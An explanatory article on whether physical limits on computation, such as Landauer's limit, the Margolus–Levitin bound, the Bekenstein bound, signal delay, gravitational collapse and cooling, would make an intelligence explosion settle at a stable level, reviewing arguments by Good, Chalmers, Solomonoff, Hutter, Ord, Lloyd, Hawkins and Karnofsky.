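# Would physical limits bring an intelligence explosion to a stable end state?

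## The question and the argument behind it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of machines designs a better one, at an accelerating rate, until machine intelligence far exceeds the human level. Because computers take up matter, use energy and give off heat, many writers infer that the process must level out, at the latest when all the matter within reach computes as well as the laws of physics allow. Others accept that such a limit exists but think it is too far away to restrain the process much, or expect growth to stall long before reaching it. A few physicists have argued that computation could go on forever.

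### Good's argument and Solomonoff's

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He declined to speculate about the later machines, since other machines would design them on principles of their own.

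In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained how building a machine more intelligent than people could lead to a series of increasingly intelligent machines. Such a machine can design a better machine than people can. Since people designed it, it can therefore design one better than itself, and its successor can do the same. The series continues only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, and the argument depends on it more than on any other.

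None of this requires faster hardware, but a separate argument does. Its usual form rests on the assumptions that computers double in speed every two years and that, from some date on, machines as able as human engineers do the work of each doubling. After the first doubling, those machines run twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, and speed passes every finite value before the four years are over. Chalmers calls this the speed explosion. He credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), though the halving series he quotes comes from a 1996 article by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

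Solomonoff's own model was about cost. He took the price of computing to halve every four years or so, and assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. Let c be the size of that community and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both set to 1 at the moment when the artificial part becomes affordable on a large scale. Let R be the yearly spending on artificial researchers, measured so that R = 1 would, at constant prices, buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year. Then

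dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where A = (ln 2)/4, so that a community of constant size 1 would double x in four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The squared term makes the growth explosive. Doubling a large community roughly quadruples the speed at which it grows, and c goes to infinity at a finite date, about eleven years from the start if R is 0.1. Solomonoff remarked that such results usually mean the equations have broken down, and he thought the critical part of the model was the continued exponential fall in the cost of computation. He predicted only that growth over the eleven years would be by a factor of at least a hundred.

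The four-year series soon stops being believable. By the tenth doubling, speed has risen about a thousandfold and a day and a half of the four years remains. The thirtieth doubling would have to take about a tenth of a second, from design to working processor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes the general point that when improvement comes in rounds, growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time per round, or generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

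### Better computers and more computers

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter uses the word computronium for the theoretically best possible computer per unit of matter. (Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT had used it in 1991 for a programmable material that could model almost any object.) Hutter's computronium is a theoretical standard for measuring growth in computation. Nobody has made any or knows what it would look like.

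Hutter then distinguishes two directions of growth. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into increasingly efficient computers. In an outward explosion, a growing amount of matter turns into computers of fixed efficiency. Computing now grows in both directions, since manufacturers make faster chips and more of them. The difference is important for bystanders because only an outward explosion competes with them for matter.

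The distinction has a simple arithmetical form. Total computing power C is the mass M of the matter that computes, multiplied by the computing power e of each unit of that mass:

C = M × e.

Inward growth raises e and outward growth raises M. If each has a maximum, e_max and M_max, their product cannot exceed M_max × e_max. Energy may impose a tighter limit, because a machine with power supply P that uses energy q per operation can perform at most P/q operations a second, however much matter it has.

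### The argument step by step

With these pieces in place, the reasoning from physics to a stable end state runs as follows.

1. Computation needs matter and energy.
2. The amounts of matter and energy within reach are finite.
3. A given amount of matter and energy supports only so much computation.
4. Total computation therefore has a ceiling.
5. A ceiling on computation is also a ceiling on capability.
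6. Whatever has a ceiling settles.
7. The laws of physics fix the level at which it settles.

If all of this holds, an intelligence explosion ends in a stable state, and physics determines the level.

Steps 1 to 4 have wide support, including among people who take the explosion seriously. Chalmers grants that the doubling cannot go on indefinitely under the accepted laws of relativity and quantum mechanics, or even in a classical universe with finite energy. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a real infinity. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where the idea has many adherents, also assumes a limit, far above human intelligence. In that entry, "hard" and "soft" takeoffs differ only in how fast they reach the limit.

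Even this part of the argument is ambiguous, though. "Finite" in step 2 could mean finite at every date or finite over all time. A civilisation that spreads outwards at a fixed fraction of the speed of light has reached only a finite volume at any date, but that volume grows with the cube of the time elapsed. It has an upper bound only if something else, such as the expansion of the universe, puts matter permanently out of reach. "Total computation" is also ambiguous. A limit on operations per second does not by itself limit the number of operations a machine can perform over its whole future, which depends on how long the energy lasts. Those who hold that computation need never end rely on these ambiguities. For the rest of the argument, it is safest to read step 4 as a claim about the rate of computation.

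Step 5 is more open to dispute, because speed and intelligence may not be the same thing. Hutter imagines a virtual world that runs faster and faster together with everyone in it. Its inhabitants would notice only that the outside world had slowed down, and it is hard to say in what sense they had become more intelligent. Step 5 is also open to doubt because better software could increase capability without any change in hardware. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with improved algorithms, which gives step 5 some support, but he offers no proof.

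Step 6 is false as it stands, because a quantity can stay below a ceiling and still swing up and down for ever. A quantity with a ceiling must converge if it also never falls, but nobody has shown that the capability of a civilisation of machines never falls. Even if it never did, it could converge to a level below the ceiling. Chalmers mentions the possibility of diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above its starting point, without any physical limit playing a part.

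This makes step 7 the most open to objection. An opponent can accept every law of physics and agree that growth settles, yet still deny that physical law determines the level at which it settles. Ord lists several limits that growth could reach first, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information available for training. Chalmers thinks the arguments give some reason to expect that speed and intelligence "might be pushed to the limits of what is physically possible". He also observes that most feedback loops in nature lose momentum for lack of resources such as energy, but he expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of machines. Neither derives the final level from physical law, and it is hard to see how anyone could without also knowing how good machines would be at finding physically possible designs.

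### What "equilibrium" could mean

People who expect growth to settle often call the result an equilibrium, a word with several relevant meanings. It can mean a plateau, where capability has stopped rising. "Computing equilibrium", which is not an established term, here means the extreme case, in which neither the amount of matter used for computing nor the computation per unit of matter can rise further.

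In thermal equilibrium, everything is at the same temperature and no usable energy differences remain. There is no fuel or starlight left, so nothing can power lasting computation.

In economics and game theory, by contrast, an equilibrium is usually a balance among agents in which none gains by changing strategy alone. Hutter comes close to this sense when he considers a virtual world of competing agents with growing computing power. He argues that evolutionary pressure should make this world "converge to a society of AIXIs". AIXI is a mathematically defined agent that scores highest on a formal measure of intelligence. No real computer can run it, so actual agents could only approach it. This kind of convergence describes what the agents become, and it is compatible with any amount of matter being used for computing.

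Computing power could plateau without the agents reaching a balance. The total could stay constant for a million years while rival systems seized it from one another. Hutter expects such competition because agents will use up whatever resources exist and then compete for them. Rivals could also reach a balance early, by agreeing to stop expanding while most of the matter around them was still unused.

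A working plateau also cannot be a thermal equilibrium, at least for computers that erase bits, as all ordinary ones do. Each time such a computer overwrites a bit of memory, it must turn at least a small amount of energy into heat, a minimum called Landauer's limit. To keep running, it needs fresh usable energy to replace what it has spent and colder surroundings to take the heat, since heat flows by itself only towards something colder. A computer at the same temperature as its surroundings, with no fuel or other source of power, has neither, so it stops.

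A plateau on which machines still compute is therefore a steady state, a condition that stays constant because energy flows through it. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape for hours while it consumes wax, and its shape doesn't show how much wax remains. Similarly, a civilisation could compute at a constant rate around a star, but unless it found another energy supply, the plateau would end when the star did and thermal equilibrium would follow.

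### What "stabilise" could mean

The verb needs the same care. Someone who says that an explosion would stabilise may be claiming that a ceiling exists, that growth converges to it, or that the system returns to it after a disturbance. One reason people run these claims together may be that the best-known model of limited growth makes all of them true at once. This is the logistic equation, which Ord uses to show how explosive growth could run out of steam. For capability A, a growth constant k and a plateau at height K, it reads

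dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

While A is small, the second term hardly matters and growth is exponential. As A nears K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. A system that starts below K always approaches it without exceeding it. If a disturbance moves A slightly away from K, the gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt).

Modest changes to the model break these properties apart. Ord stresses that self-improvement comes in rounds and not as a smooth flow. In rounds, the logistic rule becomes

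next A = A + kA(1 − A/K),

where k is now the growth per round, and it settles at K only if k is no greater than 2. With faster growth than that, A typically overshoots K, drops below it and overshoots again, without ever coming to rest. An overshoot is impossible if K is an absolute physical maximum. It is quite possible if K is the level that a regular supply of energy can sustain and the system has a reserve to burn through in the meantime.

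Recovery from a disturbance requires a further assumption, that past events don't change the ceiling K. The logistic equation builds this in by treating K as a constant. Suppose that machines have converted all the matter within reach, spending most of their fuel to do so, and that a war or a stellar explosion then destroys half of what they built. Rebuilding takes energy. If too little remains, computing power stays at the lower level or keeps falling, even though growth had earlier converged to its ceiling, as the argument from physics implies.

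## The physical laws that limit computation

The claim that a given amount of matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation rests on several laws of physics. Energy limits how many bits a computer can erase and how fast it can change state. Energy and size together limit its memory, the speed of light limits how quickly its parts can exchange signals, and gravity limits how much matter can occupy a given space. Some of these limits are better established than others, and for most machines only one or two are close enough to matter.

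### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that to erase one bit, a computer must release heat of at least

Q = kT ln 2

into its surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The resource in question is energy: at 300 K, a power supply of one watt can pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second.

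Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two different states of the memory become one. The microscopic laws of physics always take different starting states to different final states, so the difference between the two must survive outside the memory, in the random motion of the surrounding molecules. This raises the entropy of the surroundings, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are possible, by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T, that increase requires releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings.

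John von Neumann had suggested in 1949 that every logical operation dissipates about kT of energy, as Reilly and Lloyd (2025) recount in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. Landauer's result is narrower, because it applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because three of its four possible inputs give the output 0, but a NOT gate doesn't, because its input can be worked out from its output. Reversible computers keep enough information to undo every step, so in principle the limit doesn't apply to them.

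Only colder surroundings can lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit, because refrigerating the computer uses at least as much energy as it saves. If a computer runs at temperature T_c inside warmer surroundings at T_h, each erasure releases as little as kT_c ln 2 of heat inside the computer. But pumping that heat out with even an ideal refrigerator multiplies it by T_h/T_c, which brings the total back to kT_h ln 2.

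Several groups have tested the limit directly. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a one-bit memory that consists of a single microscopic bead in a trap with two wells. A bead in one well stands for 0 and a bead in the other for 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters changed the shape of the trap so that the bead finished in the same well wherever it had started. As they made the erasures slower, the average heat settled at kT ln 2. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) extended the tests to magnetic memory, which is closer to a practical device. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) reports a similar result for a tiny mechanical switch, and also that the heat varied with the rate of failed resets much as theory predicts.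 (A reset that sometimes fails leaves some uncertainty about the bit, so its minimum cost is lower.)

*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) surveys further tests, including one on a single atom. In another, experimenters moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing any known information, and the energy lost was much less than kT ln 2. This supports the other half of Landauer's claim, that operations that lose no information have no such minimum energy loss. The paper also argues that the limit follows rigorously from statistical physics. If so, the experiments check a result that was already in little doubt.

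Recent research has mostly refined the limit for realistic conditions. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reviews versions for erasure in a finite time, for small heat baths and for surroundings that are out of equilibrium. The finite-time versions are the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that a device can approach kT ln 2 only by erasing very slowly. A fast computer must therefore use more energy to erase each bit.

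Present-day computers are far from the limit. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per irreversible operation, some 35,000 times the minimum at room temperature. Chattopadhyay and colleagues put the excess for modern computers at a factor of a billion. Both figures can be right only if the larger one includes much more than transistor switching, such as the energy used to move data.

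### The limit on speed

Even a computer that wastes no energy needs to have some, and a faster one needs more. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that an isolated quantum system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, takes at least

t = πħ/2E

to change into a fully distinguishable state. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If every logical operation requires one such change, a computer can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. One kilogram of matter has an energy mc² of 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Unlike Landauer's limit, this one concerns the energy a computer contains. In principle the same joule can serve for one operation after another.

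The proof takes only a few lines. A quantum system that changes at all is in a combination of states with different energies Eₙ, each with some probability pₙ. Each part of the combination behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy, so that after a time t it has turned through the angle x = Eₙt/ħ. The system is fully distinguishable from its starting state when the hands, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. At that moment the averages of cos x and sin x are both zero. Now, for any x ≥ 0,

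cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Taking the average of both sides leaves 0 ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ), and so t ≥ πħ/2E.

An older bound, by Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm, uses the spread of a system's energies, whereas Margolus and Levitin use the average. The older bound alone would allow a system with modest average energy but an enormous spread to change arbitrarily fast, which the newer proof rules out. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) showed in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* that the two bounds together are tight, so no bound that uses only these two quantities can be stronger.

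Hans-Joachim Bremermann had arrived at a similar figure in 1962 by combining mc² with the uncertainty principle. His limit, mc²/h with h = 2πħ, allows 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram, a quarter of the figure above. According to Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), critics objected that such limits misinterpreted the relation between energy and time. The similarity between the two results is unsurprising, because the only rate that can be formed from an energy and Planck's constant is E/h times a numerical factor. That factor depends partly on what one counts. A system can flip back and forth between two states at the full Margolus–Levitin rate, but Margolus and Levitin found that it can run through a long sequence of different states only half as fast.

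The Margolus–Levitin bound is a theorem about quantum systems whose governing rule, or Hamiltonian, stays the same over time. Sönnerborn (2025), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, notes that the bound does not in general extend to systems with a changing Hamiltonian, such as a quantum bit that an outside device drives with varying pulses. One could apply the theorem to the bit and the device together, but then the device's energy counts too. Sönnerborn also worked out exactly which systems reach the limit, including those in uncertain or "mixed" states. All of them use only two energy levels, the lowest and one other.

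Applying a limit on changes of state to computation assumes that each operation requires a change to a new distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a design that avoids this requirement. In his design, a clock register counts the G steps in a calculation. The machine starts in a superposition of many clock readings, which forms a wave about as wide as the calculation is long. There are idle steps at either end, so the machine has done no real work at the outset. The wave then moves along the line of steps like a particle. By the time it has passed the last real step, the machine has carried out all G operations, but the wave has moved only about twice its own width, so the machine has passed through only about three distinguishable states. The number of operations per second for each joule therefore grows in proportion to G,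 which can be arbitrarily large.

Jordan still expects a limit on computing speed to follow from further assumptions about how many bits fit into a volume, how fast signals travel, and perhaps how strong the forces between components are. He leaves open whether a machine like his could cope with noise. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, repeats his point that energy alone does not determine computing speed. So 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second is a proven limit on how often an isolated kilogram can change state, but only a plausible limit on how fast it can compute.

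It is also unclear how close a real computer could come to this figure. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) points out that a useful computer needs much more structure than a succession of distinguishable states, so it may not be able to reach the bound. Lloyd observes that individual quantum gates do reach it, if E is the energy of the interaction that flips the bit. That energy is a tiny fraction of the mc² of the atoms involved.

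### The limit on memory

A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits of information. Jacob Bekenstein proposed this bound in 1981. For one kilogram in a sphere with a volume of one litre, and hence a radius of about 6 centimetres, it allows 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. The resource it limits is memory, since a computer that can be in W distinguishable states can store at most log₂ W bits.

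Bekenstein used black holes to derive a limit on the information an object can hold. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from view. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot decrease. For the law to hold here, the black hole must have its own entropy, which must increase by at least as much as the object had. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, and the object's energy and size determine the smallest possible increase in that area. The object's energy and size therefore also limit how much entropy it could have had, and so how much information it could hold.

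A related limit caps the information in a region at about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface area. Jordan, who gives this figure, writes only that physicists think the limit holds. He also warns against deriving a maximum clock speed from such limits, because the meaning of "nearby" may be unclear where gravity and quantum effects are both strong. Both limits are less secure than Landauer's limit or the Margolus–Levitin theorem because they depend on black-hole thermodynamics, which no experiment has tested directly and which is not yet backed by a complete theory of quantum gravity.

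This uncertainty matters little in practice for computers of ordinary density. Lloyd instead used the thermodynamics of hot radiation to estimate that a kilogram's worth of energy in a litre could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. That is almost eleven orders of magnitude below Bekenstein's bound, which only a black hole reaches.

### Signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 2R/c to cross a computer of radius R. If each component performs f operations a second, it performs at least 2Rf/c operations in that time. Doubling f therefore increases the delay, measured in operations, as much as doubling R. This limit follows from special relativity and is as secure as any limit on computation. It restricts how closely the parts of a computer can work together, but not how much they can do separately.

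An online essay, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, applies the idea to artificial minds. To a mind that runs a million times faster than a human brain, a year passes in about thirty seconds of real time, and light seems to travel at 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of an airliner. A signal to the other side of the Earth takes at least 0.067 seconds, which this mind would experience as a wait of nearly 19 hours. At a billion times human speed, light would cover 30 centimetres in each of the mind's own seconds. (The essay gives 300 centimetres, which is ten times too high.)

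According to the essay, very fast minds would have to be small, and a population of them would split into isolated cultures, as human groups did when news travelled on foot. Even a single world government would be unlikely at such speeds. These conclusions go further than the physics, because a mind that needed to coordinate with distant ones could run more slowly for a while, as a commenter on the essay points out. The physics does establish that each increase in speed reduces the size of the region that can act as a single unit from one moment to the next.

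### Gravitational collapse

A computer could keep growing by adding components, but if it stays equally dense, it eventually becomes a black hole. Suppose that it is a sphere of N components, each of mass m, with density ρ. Its mass is M = Nm. Its volume is also proportional to N, so its radius grows only as the cube root:

R = (3Nm/4πρ)^(1/3).

A body becomes a black hole if it lies entirely within its Schwarzschild radius, R_S = 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant. This radius is proportional to N. The ratio R_S/R therefore grows as N^(2/3), and however small it is at first, it reaches 1 for a large enough N. Setting the two radii equal gives the maximum size:

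R = c√(3/(8πGρ)).

At the density of water, this radius is 4.0 × 10¹¹ metres, or 2.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A sphere of that size would have a mass of 2.7 × 10³⁸ kilograms, about 140 million times that of the Sun.

A real computer of this kind would collapse much sooner, because real matter compresses and the derivation assumes it does not. No known force can stop a cold body with more than about two or three times the mass of the Sun from collapsing under its own weight.

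The builders could avoid collapse by spreading the machine out, for example as a swarm of separate computers in orbit. But its radius would still have to exceed 2GM/c², so a signal would take at least 4GM/c³ to cross it. That is about 20 microseconds per solar mass, or more than seven months for a machine of a trillion solar masses, roughly the mass of a large galaxy. Collapse therefore limits how much matter can compute within a given signal delay, and so how large a closely coordinated machine can be, but it does not limit the total amount of computation if there is enough room.

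### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined several of these limits by asking what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if only the laws of physics restricted it. He called it the "ultimate laptop". *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* describes it as a hypothetical limiting case in which all the machine's mass-energy goes into the desired computation.

Under the Margolus–Levitin bound, a one-kilogram computer that used all its mass-energy, 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Parallel processing does not change this total, because N logic gates sharing the energy equally would each run at 1/N the speed of a single gate with all of it.

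To estimate the memory limit, Lloyd looked for the form of a kilogram's worth of energy in a litre that has the most entropy, and so the most possible states. He approximated it as thermal radiation, which has a temperature of 5.9 × 10⁸ K at this energy density. Its entropy is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Other kinds of particle would raise the result only slightly, and even 10,000 times as many species would raise it only tenfold.

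Each bit can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, which is the laptop's speed divided by its memory. Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop, long enough for each bit to flip about 10¹⁰ times. The laptop is therefore much better at running many separate calculations than a single long one in which every step depends on the last.

Nobody could build the machine Lloyd describes. Its ordinary matter would have to turn completely into radiation, and the only known way to do that in a laboratory is to bring it into contact with an equal amount of antimatter. Lloyd allows the protons and neutrons to disappear in his calculation because a black hole could form and evaporate inside the machine. The radiation would then press on the case at about 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals, around a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. Lloyd compares the memory to "a little piece of the Big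 Bang" and thinks packaging problems alone make the limit unlikely to be within reach.

Controlling the machine is at least as serious a problem. From outside, it would look like a hot, disordered gas, but to compute it would have to be in an exactly specified state and isolated from everything its operators did not control. Existing quantum computers work at low energies and temperatures for this reason.

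Errors would also produce heat, because correcting an error means erasing the record of it. Lloyd calculated that the laptop could radiate at most about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second from its surface. At 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits, to replace the energy it radiated. At that rate, it would radiate the equivalent of its entire mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that such a computer would have to run more slowly than the laws of physics allow.

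He also considered compressing the kilogram into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, which would leave the speed unchanged but reduce the memory to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. A signal could go around the hole in about the time it takes to flip a bit, so this machine would suit calculations in which each step depends on the last. However, it would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, having performed some 10³² operations. Knowing whether anyone could program a black hole, or read the answer in its radiation, would require a theory of quantum gravity that does not yet exist.

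A less extreme version keeps the matter solid. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, each of which could in principle store a bit. If ordinary electromagnetic forces flip each one 10¹⁵ times a second, the total is about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Lloyd thought the limits on memory would be easier to approach than the limits on speed, since experimenters had already stored bits on single nuclei and atoms. But so much memory would be slow to use, since reading just 10²³ bits through a channel that carries 10¹² bits a second would take thousands of years.

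### Which limit comes first

The laptop's speed is far beyond anything practical partly because the calculation leaves out cooling. A computer that runs for years must get rid of heat as fast as it produces it, and if it erases bits as it works, this need for cooling is by far the tighter limit.

Suppose a one-litre cube floats in empty space and loses heat only by radiation. Its surface area is 0.06 square metres, so at 300 K it radiates at most about 28 watts. If each operation erases one bit, Landauer's limit then allows about 10²² operations a second. The mass-energy bound for one kilogram, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, is more than 28 orders of magnitude higher. To erase that many bits a second at 300 K, the cube would have to shed 1.6 × 10³⁰ watts, about 4,000 times the output of the Sun.

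A hotter machine can erase more bits per second, because the power it radiates grows as T⁴ while the minimum energy per erasure grows only as T. The erasure rate therefore grows as T³, so raising the temperature from 300 K to 3,000 K, at which few materials are still solid, increases it a thousandfold. A coolant could raise the limit further, to 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations a second if it carried one megawatt out of the litre at 300 K, though it would have to release that heat somewhere else. The table compares these results with Lloyd's for a one-kilogram, one-litre machine.

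| Assumption | Maximum operations per second |
|---|---|
| All mass-energy drives operations (Lloyd) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| One bit per nucleus in ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ |
| One erasure per operation, 1 MW of cooling at 300 K | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| One erasure per operation, radiating at 3,000 K | 10²⁵ |
| One erasure per operation, radiating at 300 K | 10²² |
| 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, radiating at 300 K | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

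A machine could sustain Lloyd's two figures only if it erased almost nothing, and even then it would have to correct its errors. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that if each operation goes wrong with a small probability ε, correcting the errors requires expelling about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of entropy per operation, so the total heat grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, however rare the errors are. With one error in 10¹⁵ operations, the cube that radiates 28 watts could perform about 2 × 10³⁵ operations a second, 15 orders of magnitude below the mass-energy bound.

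A machine's computing power is its mass times its computing power per kilogram, but cooling limits can make the second fall as the first grows. A compact machine produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. If its mass grows a thousandfold at the same density and temperature, its surface grows only a hundredfold, and so does the number of bits it can erase each second. Each kilogram then does a tenth as much work. Dividing the machine into many small ones avoids this loss if they are far enough apart not to heat one another. But distance increases signal delay, so a machine that keeps growing outward eventually either does less work per kilogram or takes longer to coordinate its parts.

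*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) applies the heat limit to data centres. It takes the electrical power a facility draws, allows for conversion losses and cooling, and uses Landauer's limit to cap the number of bits the computers can erase each second. To turn this cap into a limit on self-improvement, it introduces another quantity, the largest gain in capability a machine can get from each bit it processes irreversibly. No law of physics gives a value for that quantity.

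## The view that growth must stop at a physical limit and settle there

Physics limits how much computing can be done per kilogram of matter and per watt of power, and a civilisation can reach only a limited amount of matter and power by any given date. Several writers conclude that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached one of these limits and then stop. On this view, machines that design better machines would affect when growth ends but not the level it reaches.

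### Where growth would stop

According to Hutter, an inward explosion stops when the matter involved has become computronium, the best computer that physics allows. An outward explosion stops when it has used up all the matter it can reach and convert. Once both have stopped, total computing power cannot rise any further.

Some physical theories, taken alone, would allow infinite computation in a finite time. Hutter mentions Zeno machines, imaginary computers in which each step takes half as long as the one before. If the first step takes a second, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. He thinks modern physics poses severe barriers to such machines and will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense, which he defines as infinite change in a finite time.

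That still leaves room for an enormous change. Hutter says that turning the whole Earth into computronium would be a reasonable approximation to a true singularity. If engineering difficulties stopped growth well before that, he expects something more like the "phase transition" described by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after it, and has doubled every fifteen years or so since the Industrial Revolution. He suggests that superhuman machines could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week.

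A transition of this kind is finite, but it does not leave the economy in a stable end state. Each of Hanson's transitions left the economy growing faster, so after another one it would reach physical limits sooner.

### Why faster improvement would not raise the limit

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, gave the best-known short version of the argument in a 2008 survey by the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections with replies, quotes it at length. Hawkins argues that if a computer could design other computers that were faster than it, progress might speed up for a while but would not lead to infinitely fast computers, because computers can only get so big and so fast. He adds that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, and that the supply of these is always limited.

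The core of this view is hard to dispute. The matter within reach and the laws that govern it are the same whether a person or a machine does the designing. If self-improvement doubles computing power every month instead of every two years, growth reaches the same physical limit 24 times sooner.

The claim about resources is too broad, though. It holds for outward growth, where twice the computing takes twice the matter, but not for inward growth, which gets more computing out of the same matter. Chip makers did this for decades by fitting more transistors onto each chip. Inward growth would therefore have to stop at a different limit. For computers that erase bits, that is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. A transistor that uses 35,000 times this minimum at room temperature can double its energy efficiency only about fifteen more times.

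Hawkins also denies that self-designing computers would ever outdo "anything humans could ever build". That would follow from a physical limit only if human engineers could eventually reach the limit by themselves, and the best physically possible designs may be too complicated for people to find. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that physics does limit how intelligent anything can be, but that the limits easily allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system.

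### How soon doubling uses up a finite stock

What makes the argument forceful is how few doublings a finite stock allows. If the mass of computing hardware starts at M₀ and doubles repeatedly, it reaches a total stock M_max after

N = log₂(M_max/M₀)

doublings. Suppose, purely for illustration, that M₀ is 10¹⁰ kilograms, or ten million tonnes. The table shows how many doublings it would take to convert various stocks of matter.

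| Matter available | Mass in kilograms | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 49 |
| The solar system without the Sun | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 58 |
| The solar system with the Sun | 2.0 × 10³⁰ | 67 |
| The Milky Way, including dark matter | 3 × 10⁴² | 108 |

If the amount of hardware doubled every two years, it would use up the planets' mass in 116 years. If it doubled every month, this would take less than five years. A starting figure that is wrong by a factor of a thousand would change the number of doublings needed by only about ten. Most of the planets' mass is hydrogen and helium, which nobody knows how to make into computers, but leaving those out removes only two or three doublings.

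The shortage would also come suddenly. Seven doublings before the matter ran out, the machines would have used less than 1% of it, and the supply would still look practically unlimited.

On the scale of the galaxy, the speed of light ends exponential growth long before matter runs out. A sphere must grow 26% wider to double in volume, so one with a radius of 1,000 light-years would take 260 years to double even if it expanded at the speed of light. The next doubling would take longer. From then on, the volume grows at most with the cube of time. This supports Hawkins on exponential growth, but the speed of light doesn't stop growth altogether.

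Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), applies similar arithmetic to the world economy. At 2% growth a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, while the galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. The galaxy is much more than 8,200 light-years across, so no one could bring in atoms from outside it in that time.

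Faster growth would end much sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years. These figures are generous because they count every atom in the galaxy, even though nothing that leaves Earth can travel more than 20 light-years in 20 years. But even a trillionfold cut in the number of atoms would remove only 40 doublings. He also cites a calculation that energy use growing 2.3% a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

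Some readers objected that an economy can grow without using more material, since people could keep finding better uses for what they have. Karnofsky answered them in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, arguing in part that such growth would require absurd valuations, such as a single experience worth 10⁷¹ times today's world economy. *This Can Go On pt 2* replies that if intuition rules out high growth over the very long run, we should reject the intuition. It favors a "simmer", in which growth slows over the coming millennia but remains significant.

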